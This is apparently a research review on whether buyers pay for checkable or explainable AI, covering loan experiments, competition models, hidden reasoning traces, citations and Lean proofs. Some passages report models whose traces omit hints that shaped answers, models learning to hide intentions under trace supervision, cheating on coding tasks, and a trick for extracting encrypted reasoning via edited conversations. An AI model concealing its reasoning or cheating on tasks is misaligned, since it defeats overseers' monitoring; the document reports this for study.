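Before choosing, the estimators saw these errors, which the researchers had measured on the company's own data. They still did not choose the most accurate model in almost three-quarters of cases. Their most frequent choice, a regression, had errors about 25% larger than that model's.

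The estimators cared more about explainability when they lacked information they needed for the task. On a scale from 1 (accuracy matters most) to 10 (explainability matters most), their answers rose by about 0.4 points when a project was unpredictable and by 0.9 when it was at an early stage. They also rose by 0.9 when the estimate was 20% over the target cost instead of 5%. One estimator saw "no need to calculate down on the last penny" when everything would look different in two months. Others said that a large overrun led to meetings in which colleagues questioned every part. When the overrun was small, the team needed accuracy to be sure that it really was small.

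This is the best evidence here that skilled users might accept lower accuracy, but the estimators accepted it largely because they used explanations to revise designs and persuade colleagues. A cost estimate is an input to a discussion, whereas a diagnosis or a tax calculation is more often a final answer. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody lost money on a bad estimate. Most of the estimators had little experience with machine learning. Their company, which funded the study, already used a method similar to comparison with past products, so some may have preferred that approach just because it was familiar.

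### Real loans and unwanted explanations

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested what people do when an explanation could affect their pay. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private American lender, according to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They reviewed requests for $10,000 loans from pairs of unemployed borrowers. An AI model put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. The loans were real, and participants knew that their response alone would decide whether the lender approved them if the researchers randomly selected it, according to the plan registered in Chan (2025), *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*.

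Chan paid one group a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research. Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. Some explanations used SHAP and could reveal that the borrower's race and gender had raised the predicted risk.

In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who received the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, a relative increase of 19.5%.

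Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations. When an explanation showed that race and gender had counted against a borrower, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, which could cost them their bonus. By not looking, they could follow the AI without knowing that it was biased. To test this account, Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two bonus groups then almost disappeared, so participants were not simply avoiding extra reading.

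Participants disapproved of the same behavior in others. When they could reduce the earnings of people who had followed a biased recommendation to get a repayment bonus, they took away 13.3% on average. The penalty was 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether the AI was biased.

The experiment gives reason to doubt that lenders will pay for explanations voluntarily. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, even though it was free, took little time to read and did not make the AI less accurate. Those who gained most from accurate predictions skipped it most often. A biased decision harmed the borrower, but L does not include the borrower's losses. According to Altiorem, the research suggests targeted mandates or access for auditors as remedies.

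However, a one-dollar bonus is a small stake, and the participants were not professional lenders. A bank can be sued for discrimination, so its compliance officer might demand the explanation that a salesperson would rather not see. Chan also tested whether people were willing to learn about bias, not whether they were willing to look for mistakes.

### Bidding for an explanation

Chan ran another experiment that removed the moral conflict. *Value of AI Explanations*, the registered plan (Chan, 2025), called for recruiting 1,000 people to predict whether a past loan applicant had repaid. An AI had labeled the applicant high-risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation giving the main reason for the label.

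The bidding rule gave people a reason to bid honestly. Each participant stated the most they would pay, and the computer then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant bought the explanation at the drawn price. Someone who values the explanation at 30 cents should therefore bid 30 cents, because a higher bid might make them pay more than that, and a lower bid might keep them from buying it for less.

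Participants bid twice, and between the bids they read a private note about the applicant's two-year employment gap. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant job loss, but this applicant had spent the time in an accredited training program.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct prediction earns $1. Without the note, 80% of applicants like this one default whatever the main reason for the label, so the participant predicts default and the explanation is worth nothing. With the note, if the employment gap caused the label, the AI has misread the gap and the applicant has an 80% chance of having repaid. If something else caused the label, the chance of default is still 80%. When the two cases are equally likely, a participant is right half the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, which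 makes the explanation worth 30 cents.

Bids fell by 25.6% after people read the note. The only group whose bids rose, by 23.7%, was the one Chan had guided through the reasoning in a short tutorial. The note always came before the second bid, so boredom or fading curiosity might explain some of the fall. Neither would explain why the guided group bid more, but the tutorial may have hinted at the answer Chan wanted.

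This result weakens the usual assumption that buyers' choices show what something is worth to them. A loan officer who knows something the AI doesn't is most likely to benefit from seeing the AI's reasons, but may not realize it. A developer could find that customers won't pay for a feature that would save them money, and might have to teach them how to use it before they buy.

### Paying for explanations that persuade

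Other experiments have found more demand. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants ran a virtual lemonade stand and could pay for an AI's business advice. They were willing to pay more for advice that came with an explanation, and they were also more willing to follow it, especially after the AI had failed.

In the lemonade game, people bought advice and explanation together, whereas Chan's bidders already had the prediction and paid only for the explanation. Customers may pay more for a product that comes with an explanation because it makes the product seem more competent, even if they would never buy the explanation alone. Most AI companies sell answers and explanations together, so the lemonade game may be closer to the market.

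Buyers who pay more for explained advice may not use it better. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, paid 752 participants according to their results and gave them relevant information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning, briefly or at length, made participants trust and agree with the AI more and use their own information less. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a similar concern from a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, who may have made worse decisions when a recommendation came with an explanation than when it came without one.

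In the break-even model, explanations like these lower d, the share of errors that users catch. A developer that sells what customers will pay for could therefore sell text that reassures them but leads them to miss more mistakes. So higher sales of a "transparent" product do not show that buyers are paying for checkability.

### What business buyers tell survey companies

Surveys of managers are weaker evidence, because respondents don't have to buy anything and the sponsors usually sell related products. Sage, which sells accounting software, reports that 71% of finance leaders would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not explain its answers. In a survey of banks by the research company FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft, 76% expected AI to make autonomous decisions. Both SAS and Microsoft sell AI to banks, and SAS kept its method for scoring Houston's teachers secret.

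Both results can be true, because Sage asked about a preference, while respondents to the bank survey gave a forecast. A manager could want explanations and still expect competitors to automate. Banks could also let AI act alone and keep an explanation of each decision for regulators, so the 76% figure doesn't measure how many would accept an opaque system.

The respondents also do different work. A finance leader has to defend accounts to auditors, and one unexplained figure can delay the whole report. A bank that screens millions of card payments cannot have a person read an explanation for each one, but it can measure the system by its total losses. Each result also suits its sponsor. Sage benefits if buyers believe accuracy alone is not enough, and SAS and Microsoft benefit if a bank believes its rivals are automating.

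Neither figure measures how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The 71% rejected a 99% accurate tool without choosing a replacement. They would lose almost no accuracy with an alternative that was 98.9% accurate, but many might change their minds if it were 79% accurate.

### Two firms under a mandate

Even if individual buyers value explanations, competition affects what they get. Mohammadi and colleagues, whose doubts about mandatory explanation came up with the break-even model, analyze a market with two firms, such as two lenders that use AI. Customers differ in how much they care about quality and in which kind of explanation suits their case. The value of a firm's product to a customer, apart from a basic value that is the same for both firms, is

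θq − p − t(1 − s)m

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality (from 0 to 1), and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an unsuitable explanation. In that term, m is the distance between the explanation the customer needs and the one the firm offers, t is the loss per unit of that distance, and s is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. At full explanation the last term is zero, because all customers get the explanation they need.

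The firms have already settled on their explanation methods. One might use SHAP and the other LIME, for example. The game then proceeds as follows:

1. The regulator sets s. Under a mandate, both firms must explain at that level. Under an optional rule, each firm decides whether to explain at that level or not at all.
2. Each firm chooses its quality. Better quality costs more, and the cost rises with the square of q.
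3. Each firm sees the other's quality and sets its price.
4. Each customer buys from the firm that offers more value.

To solve the game, one works backwards. A firm choosing its quality predicts the prices that will follow, and the regulator predicts both.

Partial explanation gives each firm some protection from competition. If one lender uses SHAP and it explains a customer's case well, while the other uses LIME and it doesn't, the first lender can charge that customer a little more without losing them. As s rises, both lenders explain every case better and this advantage shrinks. At full explanation, customers choose between the lenders only on price, so the two undercut each other.

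When the firms use different methods and customers choose mainly by explanation, both firms offer the same quality and charge the same price, t(1 − s). The table shows a market of 1,000 customers in which t is $72 and each firm spends $1,000 on quality.

| Level of explanation required | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $72.00 | $35,000 |
| 50% | $36.00 | $17,000 |
| 90% | $7.20 | $2,600 |
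| 100% | $0 | −$1,000 |

Neither firm can recover the cost of quality at a price of zero, so both leave the market. A rule meant to help consumers can therefore leave them worse off, because they have nothing to buy.

The table also shows how narrow this result is. Customers gain from every increase in explanation up to the point where the firms leave, because they pay less and understand more. In this example the firms break even at about 97%, so a regulator could require nearly full explanation without driving them out. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandates generally raise total welfare compared with optional rules, but add nothing where customers care mainly about quality, since both firms would then explain voluntarily. Without a rule, the two firms in the example would choose about 94%. They would hold some information back, even though explaining costs them nothing, because full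 explanation would start a price war.

The argument that a mandate does harm is weaker when both firms use the same method. If the mandate is above a certain level, 89% with the numbers used here, the model has no equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that both firms would stick with. The researchers count this as a bad outcome for everyone. But a model without an equilibrium makes no prediction, so it does not show that customers would suffer.

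### Testing the model's assumptions

The price war happens only if the two firms differ in nothing but explanation. Real lenders also differ in their branches, apps, speed of decisions and existing customers, and they have to cover the cost of the money they lend. American lenders have had to give refused applicants reasons for decades, and the price of loans has not fallen to zero. This suggests that lenders would still compete on other features under a strict rule, though it doesn't test full explanation, because American lenders only have to give the principal reasons.

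The model also assumes that customers can compare explanations before they buy. A loan applicant usually sees one only after a refusal, and most people never see one. If customers don't know how well a firm explains its decisions, the firm can't attract them by explaining more, so firms are less likely to explain their decisions voluntarily than the model implies. An organization that buys AI software, however, can test the explanations first.

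Mohammadi and colleagues also assume that explanation never lowers quality, and this assumption matters more to the question of who will pay for answers that are easier to check but less accurate. They base it on Rudin's argument that simple models often perform as well as complex ones. The assumption is reasonable for credit scores, where measured losses are small, but not for the school mathematics experiment.

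Suppose that in the example a mandate makes answers less accurate, which lowers the quality of each firm's product from 12 to 8. Customers choose by comparing the two firms, so an equal loss at both changes neither prices nor profits. A customer who cares a lot about quality loses $4, and the average customer loses $2. The mandate passes the whole cost to customers, which solves the competitive problem that Leike described.

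That result also assumes that everyone buys from one of the two firms whatever happens. If customers could go without the product or use a foreign one that the law does not cover, the firms would have to cut prices or lose sales, and would bear part of the cost. A mandate on general chatbots would therefore cost developers more than a mandate on lenders, because someone who wants help with an essay has far more alternatives than a borrower who needs a loan.

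### What field data would show

The best evidence would come from a developer that sold two versions of the same product and randomly varied their relative price. One version might be 95% accurate and hard to check, and the other 93% accurate and easy to check. Each business customer would see both, with the checkable version costing 20% less, the same, or 20% more. If half of the customers chose it at the same price, the typical buyer would value checkability at about two percentage points of accuracy. To detect a 10-point difference between prices in the share choosing it, the developer would need roughly 390 customers at each price, which a large software company could easily find.

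A test of demand would need to track renewals as well as first purchases, because Chan's bidders undervalued explanations until someone showed them how to use them. Renewals after a year would show whether customers still wanted the checkable version after using it. The developer could also plant known errors in a sample of practice answers and record how many of them users caught, which would measure d directly. Customers who renewed but caught no more errors would be paying for reassurance.

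The trial would also have to record who bears the loss when an answer is wrong. A hospital that pays for its own mistakes might choose differently at the same price from a lender whose mistakes fall on applicants, and only the hospital's choice would reflect most of the harm.

Researchers can use existing sales data to answer narrower questions. Once the federal disclosure rule ends, hospitals' contracts may show how much they value model cards. Government bids could be more useful if agencies published separate scores for accuracy and explainability, because a winning bid with a lower accuracy score would show that the buyer accepted less accuracy. Subscription records would help only where a company had added or removed checkable answers without also changing the model or the price.

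## What AI developers sell: reasoning traces, summaries and citations

Since 2024, developers of general-purpose AI models have several times started or stopped showing customers how a model reached its answer. Customers sometimes complained loudly. The developers' pages and forums show what changed afterwards, but not how many customers left or what any of them would have paid.

### Hidden traces and fuller summaries

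OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of its first reasoning model when it released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring traces for misbehavior. The company argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the traces to follow its policies or please users. It did not want customers to see traces without that training. OpenAI admitted that hiding them had disadvantages. It gave customers a summary instead, and said it was teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

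Willison objected, as a developer who builds on such models, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training models on its reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let customers read its whole reasoning trace. Within three weeks, OpenAI began to show longer summaries of its o3-mini model's reasoning. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) presents the change as following R1's release. OpenAI said users had told it that seeing the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*. Some users complained that they still got only a summary.

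This is the clearest case of a leading developer showing more of its model's reasoning because customers wanted it, although competition from DeepSeek probably mattered as much. OpenAI could move quickly because it did not change how the model reasons. It added a step afterwards that removes unsafe content from the trace, simplifies difficult ideas and can translate the result.

### Google's switch and the protest

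Google showed the raw traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for developers, until May 2025, when it replaced them with summaries. Developers protested in a long forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. One wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was now more valuable to them than Gemini. Another threatened to move all their applications to other models.

VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers lost traces that could show where Gemini's logic had failed when it gave a wrong or unexpected answer. These developers were using the traces to find mistakes, so their protest is better evidence of demand for checkability than a survey in which people say they like transparency.

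Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, wrote the company's main reply, according to TechIssuesToday. In *Massive Regression* he accepted that the value of raw traces "is clear" and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He defended the change for the Gemini app on the grounds that very few of its users read the traces. A second reply from Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to find faults. A year later, the company's API still returned only summaries, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

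Kilpatrick wrote that the summaries did not affect the model, which still reasoned in full. Google had therefore made answers harder to check without making them more accurate, and its subscription records from May 2025 might show how much customers minded. But Google had also recently updated the model, and several people in the thread thought the new version was worse, so customers who cancelled that month could have done so for either reason.

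### What the latest models show

Anthropic showed raw traces when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries with Claude 4 that May. For a time, customers could still ask for full traces. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Extended thinking* directs anyone who needs them for Claude 4 models to the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* directs customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service to their account team. This was the closest thing to a market in raw traces, but Anthropic didn't publish a price or the number of buyers.

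Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, no longer mentions the sales team and says that no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic may still make private arrangements. In late 2026, customers who reach these models through their own software get the following.

| Model | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | No | If the customer turns it on |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | No | If the customer turns it on |
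| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | No | If the customer turns it on |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Not needed |

All three American companies charge for the whole reasoning trace, even though they return at most a summary. OpenAI says some customers may have to verify their organization to get summaries from its latest models.

The entry for DeepSeek comes from its *Thinking Mode*. DeepSeek reveals little extra by showing its traces, because it publishes its models' weights and anyone with enough computers can run the models and read the traces. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released for others to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the models OpenAI runs itself will not offer raw traces "for the time being".

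A buyer who insists on raw traces can therefore get them, usually by accepting a model somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. This is close to the choice between a checkable model and an unconstrained one. Sales of open models do not show how many buyers choose them for the raw traces, because these models are also cheap and easy to adapt.

### Why developers keep traces hidden

Developers hide traces partly to prevent distillation, in which a company trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Traces are especially useful for this because the weaker model can learn from them how to work through a problem as well as what to answer.

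Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. Few customers miss raw traces, but a rival that catches up can compete for all of a developer's customers.

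The defenses have become stricter. In a conversation of several messages, the customer's software sends the earlier traces back in encrypted form so that the model can continue its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user who edited the earlier messages could get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning. Anthropic's system now rejects a request if anyone has changed the conversation, unless the customer has chosen to drop the affected traces. This rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since the end of August 2026.

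Honest buyers bear some of this burden. In Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt, distillers ask for insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning", and a cautious analyst might ask for the same thing. Anthropic says it recognizes distillers by the volume and repetition of their requests, so one analyst should not attract attention. But some Claude models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the answer.

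### Who is content with a summary

A raw trace takes a long time to read. In the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a customer describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a puzzle in the summer of 2026. One of 12 identical-looking coins is either too heavy or too light. The customer asked for a strategy, with a proof, for finding that coin and determining whether it is heavy or light in three weighings on a balance.

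The model produced 3,305 tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, each about three-quarters of an English word. Of these, 2,588 (78%) were hidden reasoning, which the customer paid for but could not see. The hidden reasoning was roughly 1,900 words, or eight minutes of reading, and the visible answer was about 540 words.

The trace would hardly help a reader check the answer to this puzzle. Any of the 12 coins could be heavy or light, so there are 24 possibilities, and a reader can follow each one through the three weighings in the answer. If every possibility leads to the right coin, the strategy works, however the model found it. A customer can sometimes get a checkable answer from a model with a hidden trace by asking for the proof.

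Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, was returning only headings such as "Polishing complete 12-coin weighing strategy with proofs". The customer in the thread wanted the whole paragraphs that the company's programming interface returned, because they gave useful context about what the assistant was doing. A summary may be enough to show someone following a long task that the model has misunderstood the request.

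A summary is less useful for finding a particular wrong step. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary and is meant to keep the main ideas, so it may leave out an arithmetic mistake in the middle of a long trace. The summary could then read smoothly even though the calculation is wrong.

### Whether a trace states what drove the answer

Even a complete reasoning trace can omit something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which models answered multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the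 time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were often longer than the ones that mentioned it.

OpenAI got a more favorable result from a broader set of 13 tests, some of which also used hints. The tests measured how well a second model could predict facts about the first model's behavior, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The second model's predictions were nearly always much better when it read the traces than when it read only the first model's actions and answers. One exception was a test of whether models adjust their views to please the user, where the traces revealed very little.

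Both sets of tests concern explainability, not correctness. A trace that omits a hint may still contain a sound argument that a reader can check. But when the hint points to a wrong option, the argument in the trace has to support a false answer, and a reader who trusts it because it looks thorough may be worse off than one who saw no trace.

### How a citation feature works

A developer can offer citations without revealing the model's reasoning trace, so citations give rivals less to copy than traces do. In January 2025, Anthropic launched a citation feature for documents that customers supply.

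Suppose a shop uses it to answer questions about a pool pump from its manual. One sentence in the manual states that the warranty covers the pump for five years. The next states that the warranty lasts one year if the pool uses salt water. The owner of a saltwater pool asks how long the pump is covered.

1. The shop's software sends Claude the manual and the question, with citations turned on.
2. Anthropic's software splits the manual into sentences. A shop that wants longer passages can divide the text itself.
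3. Claude writes its answer and indicates which sentences support each claim.
4. The software copies those sentences from the manual and attaches them to the claims, along with their position or page number.

Software does the copying, so Anthropic guarantees that the quotation is genuine and that the reference leads to a real place in the manual. It does not guarantee that the sentence supports the claim, that the manual is correct, or that Claude has found every relevant sentence. If Claude answers "five years" and cites only the first sentence, the answer is wrong even though the quotation is accurate. The owner would have to read the next sentence to notice.

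The web search tools of OpenAI and Google attach a web address to part of the answer. The reader has to find the relevant passage on the page, which takes longer than reading a quoted sentence, and the page may have changed. Finding sources can make the answer more accurate as well as easier to check, as with the retrieval tools that lawyers use.

### Developers' figures and outside tests

Anthropic announced that its citation feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most systems that customers had built, but did not explain the measure in the announcement. One customer, the financial software company Endex, reported that invented sources and formatting errors had fallen from 10% to zero. This is believable because the copying step is designed to prevent these errors, but the figure does not measure how often a genuine quotation failed to support the claim.

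Outside researchers have mostly tested web search, which is harder than citing a document the customer has supplied. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang at Stanford University checked the answers of four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences. Answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so a company that followed its users' ratings might have made its product harder to check.

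A larger test in 2025 suggests that the problem lasted. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, in 31% of the answers. Newer models may do better.

The developers do not seem to have published a comparison of the same model's accuracy with and without citations. Citations cost customers little, at least at Anthropic, which does not charge for the quoted text as output.

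### Paying for reasoning that is easier to monitor

More readable reasoning costs measurably more to run. OpenAI trained models of different sizes, the largest with roughly a hundred times as much initial computing as the smallest, and let each reason for different lengths of time. A small model that reasoned for a long time could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its traces revealed more about its behavior. OpenAI suggests that a larger model does more of its reasoning inside the network, where nobody can read it.

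If the small model costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens, each of its answers costs 50% more. OpenAI did not count the extra waiting time. It also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

There is no sign that customers pay for reasoning that is easier to monitor. They can already choose one of OpenAI's smaller models and set it to reason for longer, but OpenAI hides the trace, so they would pay more and receive only a summary. OpenAI benefits because it can monitor the full trace, and perhaps so do people whom a misbehaving model might harm. OpenAI writes that developers may have to pay the cost themselves to release more capable models safely.

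Competition, however, encourages developers to shorten traces, because shorter traces are cheaper to generate. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to give correct answers with less reasoning. Another model then scored each trace from 0 to 4 for whether it was understandable and contained all the reasoning behind the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

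They then trained the shortened model again, rewarding traces that carried more information about the answer. For each question the model writes several traces with an answer to each. Before an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward for one of them is

log [probability of the answer given its own trace ÷ average probability of that answer over all the traces]

Suppose there are four traces. The answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others, so the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

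This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. For example, if shortening had cut a trace from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, the repaired version would be about 1,200 tokens. The model did at least as well as before on two other tests, so this gain in readability required more computing but did not reduce accuracy. But the reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, and another model judged the traces, so it is uncertain whether people would find more mistakes in them.

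### Changes to training

Developers have a safety reason not to train models to produce the traces customers prefer. OpenAI found in 2025 that strong supervision of a model's reasoning trace could teach the model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. A company that rewarded the traces its customers liked best might get tidier text that revealed less.

Developers have graded some reasoning traces during training anyway, but by mistake rather than in response to demand. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI's grading models could see the traces of the models they graded, and notes that Anthropic had made a similar error.

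DeepSeek is the exception because it accepted a small loss in performance to suit readers. It trained R1 with a reward for keeping its reasoning traces in one language, but this did little to help anyone find an error.

In other cases, demand seems to have affected how developers train models to answer. OpenAI trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from its hidden reasoning trace in its answers, and an Anthropic employee said when the citation feature launched that Claude was trained to cite its sources. Neither company has reported whether this training made its model less accurate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could add or shorten the summaries that followed customers' complaints without changing the model that produced the answer.

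## Machine-checked proofs and software: buying answers a program can verify

Even with summaries and citations, a person still has to check the answer, and busy people often don't. In mathematics and some kinds of software, a computer program can check it instead. The buyer then doesn't have to follow the reasoning or trust the model that produced the answer.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs in a formal language, where every symbol has one exact meaning. Most recent AI work in mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean. This is a complete Lean proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

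```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement comes before ":=" and the proof comes after it. The command "rfl" makes Lean work out both sides from their definitions and compare them. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein’s Lemma in Lean* (2025) explains that 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 (the next whole number), which is how Lean defines 2. If someone changed the 2 to a 3, Lean would reject the line.

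People and models can search for a longer proof by any method. Lean turns the result into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects them, so a reader has to trust only the kernel. The kernel applies fixed rules, whereas the verifier in the prover-verifier experiment was a trained model that a clever prover could fool.

A kernel can still contain programming errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An older version of a separate checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the flaw. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one under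 close supervision and proved it consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). With eight processor threads, this kernel checks Lean's whole mathematical library, more than 2 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

### A proof that people also understood

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model, along with Lean proofs of many of the results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined the Lean files in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He counted 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

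OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November 20, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had a personal interest in another of that autumn's results. In 2008 he and Andris Ambainis conjectured something about polynomials that would limit what quantum computers can do. It concerns the influence of a bit, which is the change in a polynomial's value when the bit flips between 0 and 1, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example with four bits:

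f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same holds for x₂.

Let f be the probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about the four bits. An ordinary computer can learn most of what it needs by reading only x₄, because f is between 0.1 and 0.4 if x₄ is 0 and between 0.6 and 0.9 if x₄ is 1. The conjecture states that every such polynomial with values between 0 and 1 has a fairly influential bit, unless the polynomial is complicated or hardly varies. If this is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, and soon estimate the quantum computer's answer. A quantum computer would then not be able to answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs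 with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) applied its research system to the conjecture, using an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day and later strengthened the result twice. Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the Lean code covers both the main theorem and the paper's statement of the original conjecture.

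Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote a shorter version for other experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson gives the Lean certificate and these experts' understanding of the proof as his two reasons for believing it. He had not yet understood it himself. Like most buyers of a checkable answer, he had to rely on something he could not have produced.

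### Checkable but unreadable

A Lean certificate can give readers good reason to believe a theorem even when the accompanying paper is so hard to read that they learn little from the proof. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

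Some certificates are also very long. In September 2026 Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The proof has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November has 17.4 million lines. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years working its ideas into a form they can explain.

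A buyer may not mind an unreadable proof if a program can check it. The security company zkSecurity gives the example of Charlie, a non-expert who wants to know whether a cryptography paper is sound. He can rely on the reputation of an expert who reviewed it, or he can check the proof with Lean, which doesn't require him to read it.

The certificate covers only the formal proof, however. OpenAI also published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The Lean proof can still establish its own theorem, but an engineer who wanted to reuse a step from the written proof couldn't assume that Lean had checked it.

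### What a formal proof costs

When an AI system fails to produce a proof that Lean accepts, the buyer usually gets no answer instead of a wrong one. This changes the break-even model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer is worth 10. An unconstrained model is right 70% of the time, and readers catch half of its errors at a cost of 1. A formal system finishes 50% of its proofs, returns nothing for the rest, and costs 2 to run. If the formal statements are correct:

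- Unconstrained: N = 7 − (0.3 × 0.5)L − 1 = 6 − 0.15L
- Formal: N = 5 − 2 = 3

The formal system is worth more once L, the loss from a missed error, passes 20. If it finished 65% of its proofs, it would be worth more once L reached 10.

In mid-2026, the loss of accuracy was still large when models had a single attempt at a hard problem. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral exams. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote an acceptable Lean proof for 6.5% of the undergraduate theorems on one try and 16% within eight tries. It proved 5% of the doctoral theorems within eight tries. Models did clearly better when they could write the same proofs in ordinary language. In Lean, they often failed because they cited library theorems that do not exist or left a proof unfinished.

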